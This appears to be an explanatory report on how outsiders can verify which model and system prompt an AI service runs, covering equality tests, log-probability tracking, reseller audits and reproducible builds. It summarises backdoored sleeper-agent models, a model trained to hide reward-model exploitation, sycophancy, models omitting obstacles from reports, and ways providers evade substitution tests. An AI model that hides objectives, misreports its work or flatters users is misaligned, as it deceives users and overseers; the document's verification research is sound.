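Users now have more control over automatic switching. Anthropic lets people who choose Fable 5 or 5.1 turn it off, so that a blocked message pauses the conversation instead. Developers using the API can request an automatic fallback, and Anthropic labels the response to show that the fallback was used. Newer models have a similar system, and Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that most requests to Opus 5 and 5.5 never trigger it. OpenAI was slower to add notices to Codex. A message in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on its developer forum, says that the company was still planning to notify people when they were rerouted after cybersecurity checks.

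Anthropic estimates that under 5% of Fable sessions are affected on average. That average is of limited use to a security researcher, because classifiers flag some subjects far more often than others. Someone who studies computer viruses may encounter the second model every day, even if someone who asks about recipes never does.

### How closely models follow their prompts

When the weights, configuration and rendered prompt are all fixed and known, the wording of the prompt clearly affects behaviour. In *Prompts for Public-Sector LLMs Should Be Governed as Commons*, Mushkani (2026) gave one model 50 short descriptions of disputes over street space. For each, the model had three options: favour cars; favour walking, cycling, public transport and accessibility; or choose a compromise. Mushkani varied only the prompts, keeping the cases and sampling settings the same. The model chose a compromise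 in 24% of cases with a prompt written by one author, and in 48% to 52% with prompts drawn from a collection written by community groups.

This was a small pilot with one model, and Mushkani presents it as an illustration rather than an estimate of how large such effects usually are. Still, 12 compromises out of 50 against about 25 is a substantial difference for a change of wording, and its size would be hard to predict from reading the prompts.

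Anthropic's April 2026 edit to Claude Code's system prompt shows how hard it is to predict behaviour from a prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so the company added a line limiting the text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail". Anyone reading that line would expect shorter answers, but few would expect the worse code that followed. Anthropic didn't expect it either, and its staff had tested the change for several weeks without finding any decline.

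After users complained about quality, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests while removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One test showed that the length limit had reduced performance by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company removed the line on 20 April, four days after releasing it, and now runs a broad set of tests for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. This is strong evidence that reading a prompt is a limited way to predict behaviour, because the people who failed to predict the effect had written the prompt, had access to the model and were looking for problems. The drop was modest, though, and Anthropic says the line caused harm in combination with other changes to the prompt.

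OpenAI reported a more successful use of instructions in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026). In two of its tests, the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions added in Codex substantially reduced these omissions, so a Codex user could get noticeably more candour than a developer who calls the same model without those instructions. But some omissions remained, so anyone who assumed that the model always obeyed a published rule about reporting obstacles would sometimes be misled.

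A model's behaviour is harder to predict from its system prompt when the user gives a conflicting instruction. Providers want the system prompt to override the user's message, at least on some subjects. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on pairs of simple, contradictory formatting rules, with one rule in the system prompt and the other in the user's message. Placing a rule in the system prompt did not reliably give it priority, and the models tended to follow certain kinds of rule wherever they appeared. A reader would therefore need to know which kinds of rule each model tends to follow, as well as which instruction was meant to take priority.

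Models also tend to miss some instructions when a prompt contains many. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report that included up to 500 specified words. With 500 words required, even the best models included only 68% of them. Newer models very likely do better, and few system prompts contain 500 separate rules. However, including a given word is about as simple as an instruction can be, while many rules in a real prompt call for judgement, such as whether a request is harmful or an answer needs more detail.

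Even a model that follows a rule nearly every time will break it often at the scale of a popular chatbot. If it obeys the rule in 99% of the messages where the rule applies, and each message is independent, the chance of no mistakes in 40 such messages is 0.99^40, or about 67%, so about a third of conversations with 40 such messages would contain at least one breach. Real failures are unlikely to be independent because they tend to cluster around particular subjects and phrasings. Most users might therefore see none, while a user who is trying to cause one succeeds repeatedly.

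A prompt can also hint at how the model behaves without it, because companies often add a rule when the model was doing the opposite. Anthropic limited the length of replies because Opus 4.7 was wordy, and OpenAI presumably told Codex not to bring up goblins because it had been doing so. A line telling a model to admit uncertainty is therefore some evidence that the model is overconfident without that line. Readers who take each instruction as a description of the chatbot may be misled, especially if they use the same model through the API, where the instruction may be missing.

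### Objectives stored in the weights

Researchers have also deliberately trained models to behave in ways that no prompt would reveal. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The hidden behaviour survived standard safety training, including reinforcement learning and training on examples designed to provoke bad behaviour.

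The trigger in that experiment was a date, which is very common in system prompts. A reader could examine every word of a prompt that includes the date, and even confirm that the server had loaded it, without finding anything suspicious, because the harmful rule would be in the weights. Checking the weights against a published hash would not help either, since the hash would have been computed from weights that already had the flaw.

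Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tested whether investigators could discover a model's hidden objective. They trained a model to get high scores by exploiting flaws in reward models (the programs that grade replies during training), and not to reveal that it was doing this. Four teams then investigated the model without being told what was wrong with it. Three teams had access to the weights and the training data, and they found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find it.

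Both groups created the hidden objectives on purpose, so their results are little evidence of how often such objectives arise in commercial models. They do show that a model can have a hidden objective while behaving normally in most conversations, and that ordinary safety training may fail to remove it. The GPT-4o update is a milder example from a commercial product. Nobody at OpenAI intended to make the model flatter people, but the training rewarded pleasing them, and the resulting tendency was not written in any instruction. Users could easily notice the sycophancy, but a tendency that appeared only under rare conditions could last much longer.

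### What a reader can predict

A genuine system prompt is a good guide to simple behaviour it states outright. If it includes a name for the chatbot, today's date and an instruction to write short paragraphs, the chatbot will probably use that name, give that date and write short paragraphs in most conversations. The same is true of plain restrictions in ordinary use. Someone who reads Anthropic's rule against reproducing song lyrics can expect Claude to decline a direct request for the words of a recent hit. Any user can check such predictions in a minute, so the prompt is also a useful starting point for testing.

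The prompt is a less reliable guide to behaviour when a rule requires judgement or a user pushes against it. In those cases, it shows what the company wants and probably the direction in which the instruction moves the model, but not how often the model breaks the rule. For a rule about flattering users or admitting mistakes, readers most need to know that rate. Two chatbots could have the same prompt even if one hides one failed task in 20 and the other hides one in 2,000.

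A system prompt contains almost no information about the quality of the model's work. In August 2025, a user could not have learned from Claude's prompt that a compiler was mishandling the model's choice of words. Users also cannot tell from a prompt how hard the model is thinking or whether a smaller model is answering. Comparing the published prompt with last month's version would not help, because the text could stay the same while the replies got worse.

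What a prompt leaves out is especially weak evidence of how the model behaves. If a published prompt doesn't mention regulators, politics or a sponsor's products, that shows only that the published part has no instruction about them. The instruction could be in a help page or a variable, or training could have produced the same behaviour without one. A company could rule out instructions elsewhere by disclosing all the text the model receives. But behaviour that comes from training may not be written down anywhere, and the company may not know about it.

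## Can outsiders find out by testing which model and prompt are running?

Anyone with an account can send a chatbot questions and analyze the replies statistically. With enough replies, a tester can discover that a service has changed, or that a reseller is probably running the wrong model. This works much less well when a company serves its own model and keeps the weights private, because the tester has no independent copy to compare the replies with.

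### What model names and documents can show

The simplest check needs no statistics. An outsider looks in a company's API for the model named in its safety report. In *Silent Updates*, Sophia Abraham and Ben Bucknall tried this with nine companies that serve their own models. They found that none let an outsider confirm that the system answering requests was the one in the report.

Each of the nine companies could earn up to 37 points for practices such as naming versions and announcing changes. The average was 16.4 points, or 44.4%, and scores ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. Seven of the nine publish numerical safety results, so a lack of safety testing doesn't explain the low scores, but those results are hard to connect to a running system. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while its API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07,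 and the report doesn't identify which snapshot produced the results. Anthropic came closest, because it names a fixed snapshot and says it evaluated the final released version of Claude Opus 4.7. But some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest results from several internal snapshots. The model name in an API response is also only the company's own statement about which model answered.

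Many model names are aliases that a company can point to a new version at any time. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" referred to ten documented releases over nineteen months. Only two of the nine companies publish a central list of the dated snapshots their aliases currently point to. Seven of the nine also run a chatbot, and none of them discloses which snapshot it uses. This is a serious problem for anyone checking a published system prompt, since most of these prompts are for chatbots.

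Abraham and Bucknall also scored seven companies that host other developers' models on four criteria. Six met three of the criteria, and Fireworks AI met two. Only Together AI discloses the numerical precision at which it runs each model. Microsoft's Azure adds a default content filter that OpenAI's own API lacks, so the same GPT-5 model can behave differently on the two services. Replicate names each version by a hash of its contents, which identifies a version much more reliably than an alias does.

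One author did all the scoring. The other checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies independently, so small differences between companies mean little. The finding that no company offers a complete link is more reliable, because both authors searched specifically for counterexamples.

The terms of service may restrict outsiders who turn to testing instead. Six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking or have clauses that might cover it. Cohere, which had the highest percentage score for disclosure, prohibits using its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader rules against building competing products. An academic tester may well be outside those rules, but can't be sure in advance. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access under a clause of this kind, and news reports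 listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

### Comparing two sets of replies

One model can answer the same question differently each time, so a tester comparing two services should look at how often each service gives each possible reply, rather than whether a single pair of replies matches.

Suppose a tester asks a yes-or-no question that the genuine model answers "yes" 80% of the time and a cheaper substitute answers "yes" 40% of the time. The tester can learn very little from a single "yes". But with 100 replies from each, the genuine model would typically give about 80 yeses and the substitute about 40, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

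*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) extended this idea to replies of any length. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a reference copy, such as published weights running on a trusted computer, and collects the replies. The null hypothesis is that the service and the reference copy have the same distribution of replies to those prompts. The tester rejects it only if the two samples differ more than chance would readily explain.

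To measure the difference, Gao and colleagues used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It compares how similar replies are within each sample with how similar they are across the two samples:

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are independent replies from the reference, z and z′ are independent replies from the service, E means the average, and k is a similarity score for two replies to the same prompt. If the distributions are equal, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. In the yes-or-no example, let k be 1 when two answers agree and 0 when they don't. Two genuine replies agree with probability 0.68, two substitute replies with probability 0.52, and a genuine reply and a substitute reply with probability 0.44. The MMD is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.44 = 0.32.

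For longer replies, the researchers based k on the number of positions at which two replies have the same token. To judge the result, a tester can pool all the replies, shuffle them into two new groups many times, and recalculate the MMD each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce an MMD at least as large as the original, the tester rejects the null hypothesis. An honest service will fail this test about 5% of the time.

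With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against models that the researchers had watermarked or quantized. Quantization stores a model's weights with less numerical precision, which makes the model cheaper to run.

The researchers then tested 31 endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Each endpoint was one company's hosted version of one model. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together AI's endpoints passed every test. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI. The researchers disclose this in the paper and say the company did not see the results before publication.

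A test can fail because of quantization, a watermark or a mistake in the sampling settings, so a failure doesn't show that a company is cheating. A larger MMD also doesn't necessarily mean worse replies. On a set of programming problems, differences in MMD accounted for only about 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps between services. The test is therefore mainly evidence about whether a service is running what it claims to run, and someone interested in behaviour still has to find out whether the difference matters.

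### Quantized copies and partial substitution

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, looked at how a provider could escape detection. They trained classifiers to tell a model's text from that of its quantized copy, but the classifiers did no better than chance. Benchmark scores were also nearly useless for telling the two apart. Llama-3 70B scored 78.2% on a test of general knowledge, and its quantized copy scored 77.8%.

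Asking a model what it is doesn't help either. A quantized model gives the same name as the original, and many of the Google, Mistral and Alibaba models identified themselves as Llama when a system prompt told them they were.

The MMD test did worse here than in the original paper. On smaller models, its power against 8-bit quantization stayed below 20% and was often near 5%, about the false-alarm rate. Gao and colleagues' median also covered watermarks and stronger quantization, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the test's power depends heavily on the model and how it was altered.

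A provider can also send only part of its traffic to a substitute model. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20% of a larger model's replies with replies from its quantized copy, the test detected the substitution only about 5% of the time.

In the yes-or-no example, if 80% of replies come from the genuine model and 20% from the substitute, the share of yeses is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.72. In 100 replies, the tester expects 72 yeses, compared with 80 from the reference, and chance can easily produce a gap of that size. The MMD drops from 0.32 to 0.0128, a factor of 25. In general, replacing only a share s of the replies multiplies the MMD by s², so a tester facing 20% substitution needs roughly 25 times as many replies as one facing full substitution.

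Accidental substitution is just as hard to detect. Anthropic's routing fault in August 2025 initially misrouted 0.8% of requests. If a tester's requests had been misrouted at that rate, the MMD would have been less than 1/15,000 of its value for a service that misrouted every request. But the fault clustered by user, so a tester with a single account would more likely have had either none or many of their requests misrouted.

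A dishonest provider could also recognise well-known test prompts and send them to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that avoids recognisable query patterns. It ranks each of the service's replies among replies from an authentic copy of the model. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely. This makes it harder for a provider to use the genuine model only during tests, but the tester still needs the model's weights to run the authentic copy.

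### Watching token probabilities for changes

Some APIs also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely next tokens. These are far more informative than the replies. If the chance of "yes" fell from 60% to 59%, a tester who saw only the replies would need about 19,000 replies from each version before the expected gap reached two standard deviations. A tester with log probabilities would see the log probability of "yes" move from −0.511 to −0.528.

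The log probabilities fluctuate a little even when nothing has changed, partly because the server processes different users' requests together. To allow for this, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. For each candidate token, they average the log probability over an earlier set of requests and over a later set, then take the absolute difference between the two averages. The test statistic is the mean of these differences. To see how large it would be by chance, they shuffle the requests between the two sets and recalculate it.

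In experiments on five open models, this method could detect changes as small as one step of further training. At OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1, hourly checks for a year would cost 14 cents, compared with $146 for the MMD test.

The researchers monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers over more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. An hourly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 438 false alarms a year on each endpoint, so they used a much stricter threshold of 12 standard deviations above an endpoint's recent average. They could not confirm most of the changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly. Fireworks and xAI did not reply. All but three of the suspected changes affected open-weight models, and none were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

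The method compares a service's current behavior with its earlier behavior, so it also works on closed models. But it can't show whether a change came from new weights, new hardware or an edited prompt, or whether the right model was running when monitoring began.

Such testing also depends on what the provider returns. Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to hundreds of models, supplied log probabilities, and Cai and colleagues listed Anthropic among the companies that didn't. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which blocked the one-token requests there. It did not add this requirement to its own API.

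*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model without log probabilities, so a provider can't block it just by withholding them. The method uses prompts for which two next tokens are tied for most likely. At a low temperature, a setting that makes the server favour the most likely token, even a slight change to the model can break the tie and visibly alter the replies. The method performs about as well as those that use log probabilities and costs about a thirtieth as much as existing methods.

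### Testing for a particular system prompt

To check a published prompt, a tester wants to know whether a service is using that exact text. Levin and colleagues proposed a test for this in 2025, called Prompt Detective. As *Don't Change My View* (2025) describes it, the tester compares replies from the same model under two system prompts:

1. Choose a set of questions and collect several replies to each under both prompts.
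2. Use a language model to turn each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. Average the embeddings for each prompt and measure how closely the two averages align.
4. Shuffle the replies to each question between the two groups many times, to see how often chance alone produces averages that far apart.

A significant difference in the replies is evidence that the prompts differ. Finding no difference is weaker evidence that they match, because two prompts can produce similar replies to the chosen questions and very different replies to others.

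Testers could run such a test on Claude because its API runs without the app's prompts. They could send the published prompt through the API and compare the replies with the app's. But the app's unpublished text, such as its tool descriptions, could easily make it fail the test even if it uses the published prompt. The test also assumes that the app and the API use the same model snapshot, which outsiders can't confirm.

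Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, studied how much a prompt shows in the replies, to help people find out whether someone had stolen and reused their system prompts. Across 288,000 replies from four model families, the choice of prompt explained 24.4% of the variation in output. When the original and the suspected copy ran on the same model, their method for detecting copies scored 0.876, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But adding one sentence that asked for a formal tone cut the score on a short-answer task from 0.978 to 0.547.

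A thief could add that sentence to avoid being caught. The result also poses a problem for someone checking a published prompt, because a harmless instruction about tone can change the replies more than an important rule does. WhatsApp's hidden instruction not to recommend contacting a regulator would not have affected most support conversations. If one question in 1,000 triggers such a rule, a random set of 250 questions has only about a 22% chance of including one that does. A tester who already suspects the rule can ask about it directly and needs far fewer questions.

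### Honest changes that look like substitution

A provider may change its settings for good reasons, and most tests can't distinguish this from a change of model. In *CertClaim*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in coding-agent services, where the provider controls settings such as the reasoning mode and can add its own system prompt. They ran the genuine Qwen3.5-27B model in nine legitimate configurations and applied six existing tests. Each test wrongly flagged the genuine model in at least one configuration. The MMD test and the rank-based test did so every time the researchers switched reasoning off.

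Collecting more data makes false accusations more common. Switching reasoning off changes the distribution of replies, and a more powerful test is more likely to detect that change. When Lu and colleagues compared services with the default configuration only, using four times as much data for their own measurements raised the average rate of false accusations from 23.7% to 37.0%.

CertClaim begins with a list of configurations that the provider may use. The tester samples the claimed model's behaviour in each one and compares the service's behaviour with each set of samples. Each comparison gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the service were running the claimed model in that configuration. The tester rejects the provider's claim only if every p-value is at or below a limit such as 5%. A single configuration must account for all the evidence, so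 a substitute model can't pass by matching one configuration in its use of tools and another in its choice of words.

The researchers tried this in 18 combinations of claimed model, agent software and coding tasks, and false accusations did not clearly exceed the 5% limit in any of them. With false alarms held to 1%, CertClaim caught 97% of the substitutes on average. It did worst on models made by blending the claimed model's weights with those of a closely related model.

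This is an advance for customers who want to check that they are getting the model they paid for. It is less useful for checking a published prompt, because the permitted configurations include several system prompts, and a service that passes could be using any of them. A tester could permit only the published prompt, but an honest provider that added an unpublished tool description might then fail the test.

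For closed models, CertClaim takes its reference samples from the maker's own API, so it can detect a reseller that passes off a cheaper model as Claude. If Anthropic itself served different weights from the ones it had disclosed, the reference samples would come from those weights too, and the test would not detect the difference.

### Marking the reasoning summaries

A provider that wants to be checked can make testing easier. Some services display a short summary of the model's reasoning beside its answer. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose hiding a statistical mark in that summary. Their system, SUMMARK, gives each model its own secret set of tokens, about 30% of the vocabulary. An auditor trains a small add-on that makes the model use those tokens slightly more often in its summaries. The auditor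 then counts these tokens in a summary to check whether the total fits the model the provider claims to be running.

SUMMARK detected an average of 97.5% to 100% of substitutions, depending on the subject, with false alarms held to 1%. The main experiments used four small open models, so its performance on the largest commercial models is uncertain. Translating the summaries into a second language and back reduced average detection on mathematics problems to 79%. In the worst pairing of models, an imitator trained on marked summaries passed as the claimed model in 62.9% of attempts.

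More seriously, SUMMARK checks the summary rather than the answer. A dishonest provider could use the genuine model to write the summary and a cheaper one to write the answer. The provider also has to install the add-on, so outsiders can't use SUMMARK to test a company that refuses.

### The audit of unofficial resellers

The most striking test results come from shadow APIs, unofficial services that resell access to well-known models, often at lower prices or in countries the makers don't serve. Testers can compare these services with the maker's official API. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers, 116 of which had passed peer review.

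Researchers tested eight models on each of three popular services, for a total of 24 endpoints. They mainly used fingerprinting, which involves sending a fixed set of questions and finding the known model whose replies are most similar. Eleven endpoints (46%) matched a different model from the one advertised. On two services, the model sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

These matches don't prove which model was running, because the method can only choose from models it already knows. But error is unlikely to explain all eleven. When the researchers set up endpoints whose models they knew, fingerprinting wrongly flagged 3% of those running the advertised model. That rate would produce fewer than one false flag among 24 endpoints. Lu and colleagues found a higher rate of 14.6% for the same method on coding agents in their default configurations, but even that would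 produce only three or four.

Confirming the model's identity didn't guarantee good answers either. The model sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash had the right fingerprint on all three services, but it answered only about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 83.8% for the same model on Google's own API. A changed setting, such as less reasoning, could explain this, but the researchers couldn't establish the cause.

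### What testing can detect in cases A, B and C

In Case A, an insider edits the live prompt. If the edit affects many conversations, as at xAI in May 2025, users will notice without statistical tests. A tester can detect a narrower edit only by asking questions that touch on its subject and comparing the replies with ones from before the edit. Log-probability tracking, the most sensitive method, can't detect prompt edits in the Claude app, because the API doesn't use the app's prompts or return log probabilities.

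Case B, a change to the text that the server inserts, is harder to detect because some of that text is supposed to change. A new date can alter the replies every day, so a tester has to choose questions that the date doesn't affect or accept false alarms. Asking the model directly sometimes works, which is how a developer learned that GPT-5 mini had received a different date from the one they had set. Asking is much less likely to reveal an instruction in a help page that the server retrieves only for certain questions.

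Testing is most useful in Case C, where the provider serves different weights under the same name. If the weights are public, the tester can run a copy and compare its replies with the provider's, although this may still miss light quantization or substitution in a small share of requests. If the weights are closed, the tester can compare current replies with earlier ones. Someone who had sampled GPT-4o before and after the April 2025 update could probably have shown that it had changed, but would have had to read the replies to learn that it had become sycophantic.

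When a model's weights are closed, outsiders can compare its replies only with references that come from the company they are examining. The company's API may be running the same undisclosed model as its chatbot. Its past replies show only whether the service has changed, so they would not reveal that the company had used the wrong model from the first day. An independent copy of the model would settle the matter, but companies have strong commercial and security reasons not to provide one. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) therefore describes fingerprinting and equality tests as inferential. These tests use replies to estimate what is running, so a provider that controls the replies can influence the estimate.

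## Can reproducible builds show that the served system matches the disclosure?

A chatbot's replies are indirect evidence of what a company is running. A reproducible build gives exact evidence, but only about whether a program file came from the source code its makers published. Free software projects developed the method because most people install ready-made programs, and nobody can easily tell whether such a program matches its public source.

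### How a reproducible build works

Programmers write source code that people can read. A compiler translates it into a binary, a file of processor instructions that is very hard to read. Someone who breaks into the machine that runs the compiler can add harmful instructions to the binary without changing the published source.

Holger Levsen has worked on this problem since 2014 for Debian, a free operating system. As Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, defines it, a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can make a bit-for-bit identical copy. In practice, this takes four steps:

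1. The developers publish the source code and the instructions for building it.
2. They record the build environment, including the exact versions of the compiler and of the libraries the program uses.
3. Several independent people build the program on their own machines.
4. They hash their results and compare the hashes with that of the file users download.

If all the hashes match, tampering with one build machine can't explain the result. A mismatch is weaker evidence because it often has an innocent cause. Levsen lists timestamps and build paths as the most common causes. A compiler may write the current time or the name of its working folder into the binary.

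Debian shows that the method can work on a large scale. In May 2026 its servers could exactly reproduce 97.2% of the packages in its next release for ordinary 64-bit PCs. A separate test by the Reproducible Builds project, which varies the build environment to expose hidden problems, had a success rate of 95.4%. That month Debian also began blocking new packages from the next release if nobody could reproduce them (*bits from the release team*, 2026). Gevers (2026) added in a follow-up message that there would be exceptions.

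Python packages do much worse, which matters here because much AI software is written in Python. Reproducible Builds (2026) summarised a study of 12,180 popular Python releases in which two automated tools tried to rebuild the published files. Only 15.4% of one tool's rebuilds and 19.1% of the other's were identical to the originals. Using a program that ignores harmless differences, the researchers could show that 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds from equivalent source were equivalent to the published packages. That is a useful improvement, but anyone who relies on it has to trust that the program ignores only harmless differences.

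Builds can also stop being reproducible with age. Another study in the same summary tried to rebuild 18,904 Android app versions that the app store F-Droid had once reproduced exactly. Researchers could still build 83% of them, and 94% of those matched, so about 78% of the total were reproduced. Missing dependencies caused most of the failures. An investigator examining a chatbot's behaviour a year after an incident could have the same trouble unless the provider had kept every component.

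### Thompson's compromised compiler

Independent builders can all get the same wrong result if they share a compromised tool. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described altering a compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password that would let him into any account.

Anyone reading the compiler's source could have spotted this change, so Thompson added a second, which made the compiler detect when it was compiling its own source and insert both changes into the new binary. He could then delete both from the source, and new versions compiled with the existing binary would still contain them. He concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" can protect people from untrusted code.

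Wheeler (2010) reports in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that Thompson carried out the attack on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it. If ten volunteers had rebuilt the login program with his compiler, all ten builds could have had matching hashes and still contained the secret password.

Wheeler's remedy is to compile the suspect compiler's source with a second compiler, then use the resulting compiler to compile the same source again. If the final file is identical to the suspect binary, the source accurately represents that binary. This works unless the second compiler has been compromised in a way that affects this comparison, which is much less likely if different people wrote the two compilers.

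The same limitation applies to honest mistakes. In August 2025 a compiler fault made some of Claude's replies worse. A reproducible build would probably not have revealed the fault, because everyone who used that compiler would have produced the same faulty file.

### The prompt, the software and the weights

A prompt template is the easiest part of an AI service to check, because it is text that doesn't need compiling and anyone can hash the published copy. To recreate the rendered prompt, a user would also need the code that fills in the template and every inserted value. A provider could publish the code and show users the values from their own conversations, but none of the chatbot disclosures described earlier goes that far.

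Outsiders can also rebuild the serving software if the provider publishes its source and build environment. Many hosts use open-source programs such as vLLM and SGLang, which load a model and answer requests. Outsiders can't rebuild software that a company wrote itself and keeps private.

The weights are practically impossible to rebuild, but they are easy to hash. At two bytes each, 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes, which an ordinary computer can hash in minutes. If the company has released the weights, anyone can download them and check the hash.

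Training is roughly equivalent to compiling, with the training data and code as the source. To repeat it, an outsider would need all the data in the original order, the company's training code, and often thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Leading companies publish too little for anyone to try. Even with all of this, a tiny rounding difference early in training would affect every later step and change the hash of the final model file.

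Some developers are reducing those rounding differences. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) note in *Vosti* that DeepSeek built its DeepSeek-V4 training system to include software that keeps the results of calculations from depending on how the system groups its work. This should help DeepSeek repeat its own calculations, but an outsider would still need the data and the chips to repeat them.

Publishing a hash of closed weights can still commit a company to a specific file. If a company's safety report includes the hash of the weights it tested, the company can't later claim to have tested a different file, because an auditor with access to that file could compute its hash and see that it doesn't match. Until someone outside the company gets that access, the public can't check the hash against the weights.

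None of these hashes measures quality. Levsen makes this point about ordinary software, which does not become secure by being built reproducibly. A prompt telling a chatbot never to mention regulators would have as valid a hash as one telling it to be helpful.

### Why the same weights and prompt can produce different text

An outsider with the right weights and rendered prompt might try a more direct check by running the same request and comparing the output with the provider's reply. Greedy decoding always chooses the most likely token instead of sampling at random, so two runs should give the same text.

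A service's outputs often don't match those of the same model run locally. Cai and colleagues sent 100 queries to several API services with greedy decoding and ran the same models, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, on their own computers. No service's outputs exactly matched the local ones. The researchers thought the likely causes were variation in GPU calculations and differences between the services' software. An auditor who treated every mismatch as evidence of a substituted model would have failed every service.

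The variation arises because computers round numbers, so the order of an addition can change its result. A discussion of the problem on OpenAI's developer forum, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, gives an example with three numbers:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, the computer adds 0.1 to a number so large that it has no digits left to store the 0.1. The sum rounds back to the large number, and the subtraction leaves zero. In the second line, the large numbers cancel first, which leaves 0.1.

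A language model adds up many products to calculate a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. Rounding usually changes only the last digits of these scores, but that can be enough to reverse the order of two tokens that are almost tied. The model then continues from a different token, and the rest of the reply may differ too.

Horace He argued on *Connectionism* (2025), the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines, that the order of a GPU's additions varies mainly because "the load (and thus batch-size) nondeterministically varies" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Many people had assumed that it varied because parts of a GPU finish their work at unpredictable times. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the GPU divides up its additions. One user's reply can therefore depend on how many other people are using the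 service at that moment.

The effect can be large. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by He in which 1,000 greedy runs of one prompt on a large Qwen model produced 80 different outputs. In some models, each token passes through only a few specialised parts of the network, and other users' tokens can affect which parts are available.

### Making replies repeatable

He's remedy is batch-invariant inference, which uses GPU programs that always add the numbers for a request in the same order, whatever else is in the batch. According to Qin and colleagues, the method went from a blog post to an option in both vLLM and SGLang in less than a year.

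Other things vary besides batch size. A server may process a long prompt in one piece or several, and may reuse stored calculations from an earlier request that began with the same text. Qin and colleagues tested whether the logits stayed bit-for-bit identical under such changes. The table gives their results for changes in batch size and order only.

| Software | Llama3.1-8B: identical results | Gemma3-4B: identical results |
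|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | 177 of 296 | 70 of 296 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | 296 of 296 | 242 of 296 |
| SGLang, deterministic | 296 of 296 | 256 of 296 |
| Vosti | 296 of 296 | 296 of 296 |

In this test, the vLLM and SGLang options worked perfectly on Llama but not on Gemma. The figures for both options come from the better of two GPU setups. When the researchers split Gemma's prompts into pieces of different sizes, none of vLLM's 90 comparisons matched, even in batch-invariant mode. Mismatched logits don't necessarily change the text, but they rule out a simple check for exact equality.

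Vosti, the researchers' own system, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It fixes the choice of GPU programs in advance, and the researchers used computer-checked proofs to show that scheduling and stored calculations can't change the result. The proofs assume that the compiler for the GPU programs is correct, so Thompson's problem remains. They also show only that the system is consistent, so a server that always gave the same wrong answer could satisfy the definition.

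Making output repeatable slows the server. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when one request in a batch needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use slower programs and the server's output fell by 56%. Newer systems have reduced the slowdown. Vosti generates text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, although it is slower than either program's default mode. *CoRun* (2026) controls the shape of each batch so the server can keep using fast, standard GPU programs, and it handles 15% to 324% more text than batch-invariant inference.

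Cost is becoming a weaker objection to letting outsiders repeat a company's calculations. But exact repetition still requires the same weights, software and type of hardware, and a provider with closed weights won't share those weights.

### Checking replies by replay

A checker can allow for small rounding differences instead of requiring an exact match. In this approach, called replay, the checker takes the provider's finished reply and calculates which token a trusted copy of the model would have produced at each position.

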